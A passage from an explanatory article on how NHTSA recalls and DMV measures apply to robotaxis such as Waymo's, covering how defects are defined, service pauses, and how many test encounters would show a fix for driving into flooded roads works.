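The scope of a recall depends on how the defect is defined. Waymo's filing, for example, concerns only higher-speed roads. NHTSA can ask whether the definition is too narrow, but it needs reports of similar incidents to make that case, and a wrong decision to drive produces no such report if the trip happens to end safely.

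Recalls are also better suited to correcting wrong decisions to drive than wrong decisions to stop. A robotaxi that stops in a fast lane without good reason could count as defective, because someone may crash into it. But a company that cancels a day of rides under a clear sky inconveniences its passengers without creating a safety defect, and NHTSA can't make it resume service. None of the measures the DMV listed in its announcement covers service pauses either. A city that wants to know whether the pauses are justified has to ask the company for its forecasts and reasons.

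Closing a recall doesn't prove that the remedy works, as NHTSA's second Autopilot inquiry illustrates. By the arithmetic above, Waymo's final software would have to handle about 300 independent encounters without a failure to show that the cars now enter impassable water less than 1 percent of the time. Waymo could stage many of these encounters on a test track, varying the depth, current, speed and lighting. NHTSA could ask to see the results before it accepts that the cars no longer need the restrictions.
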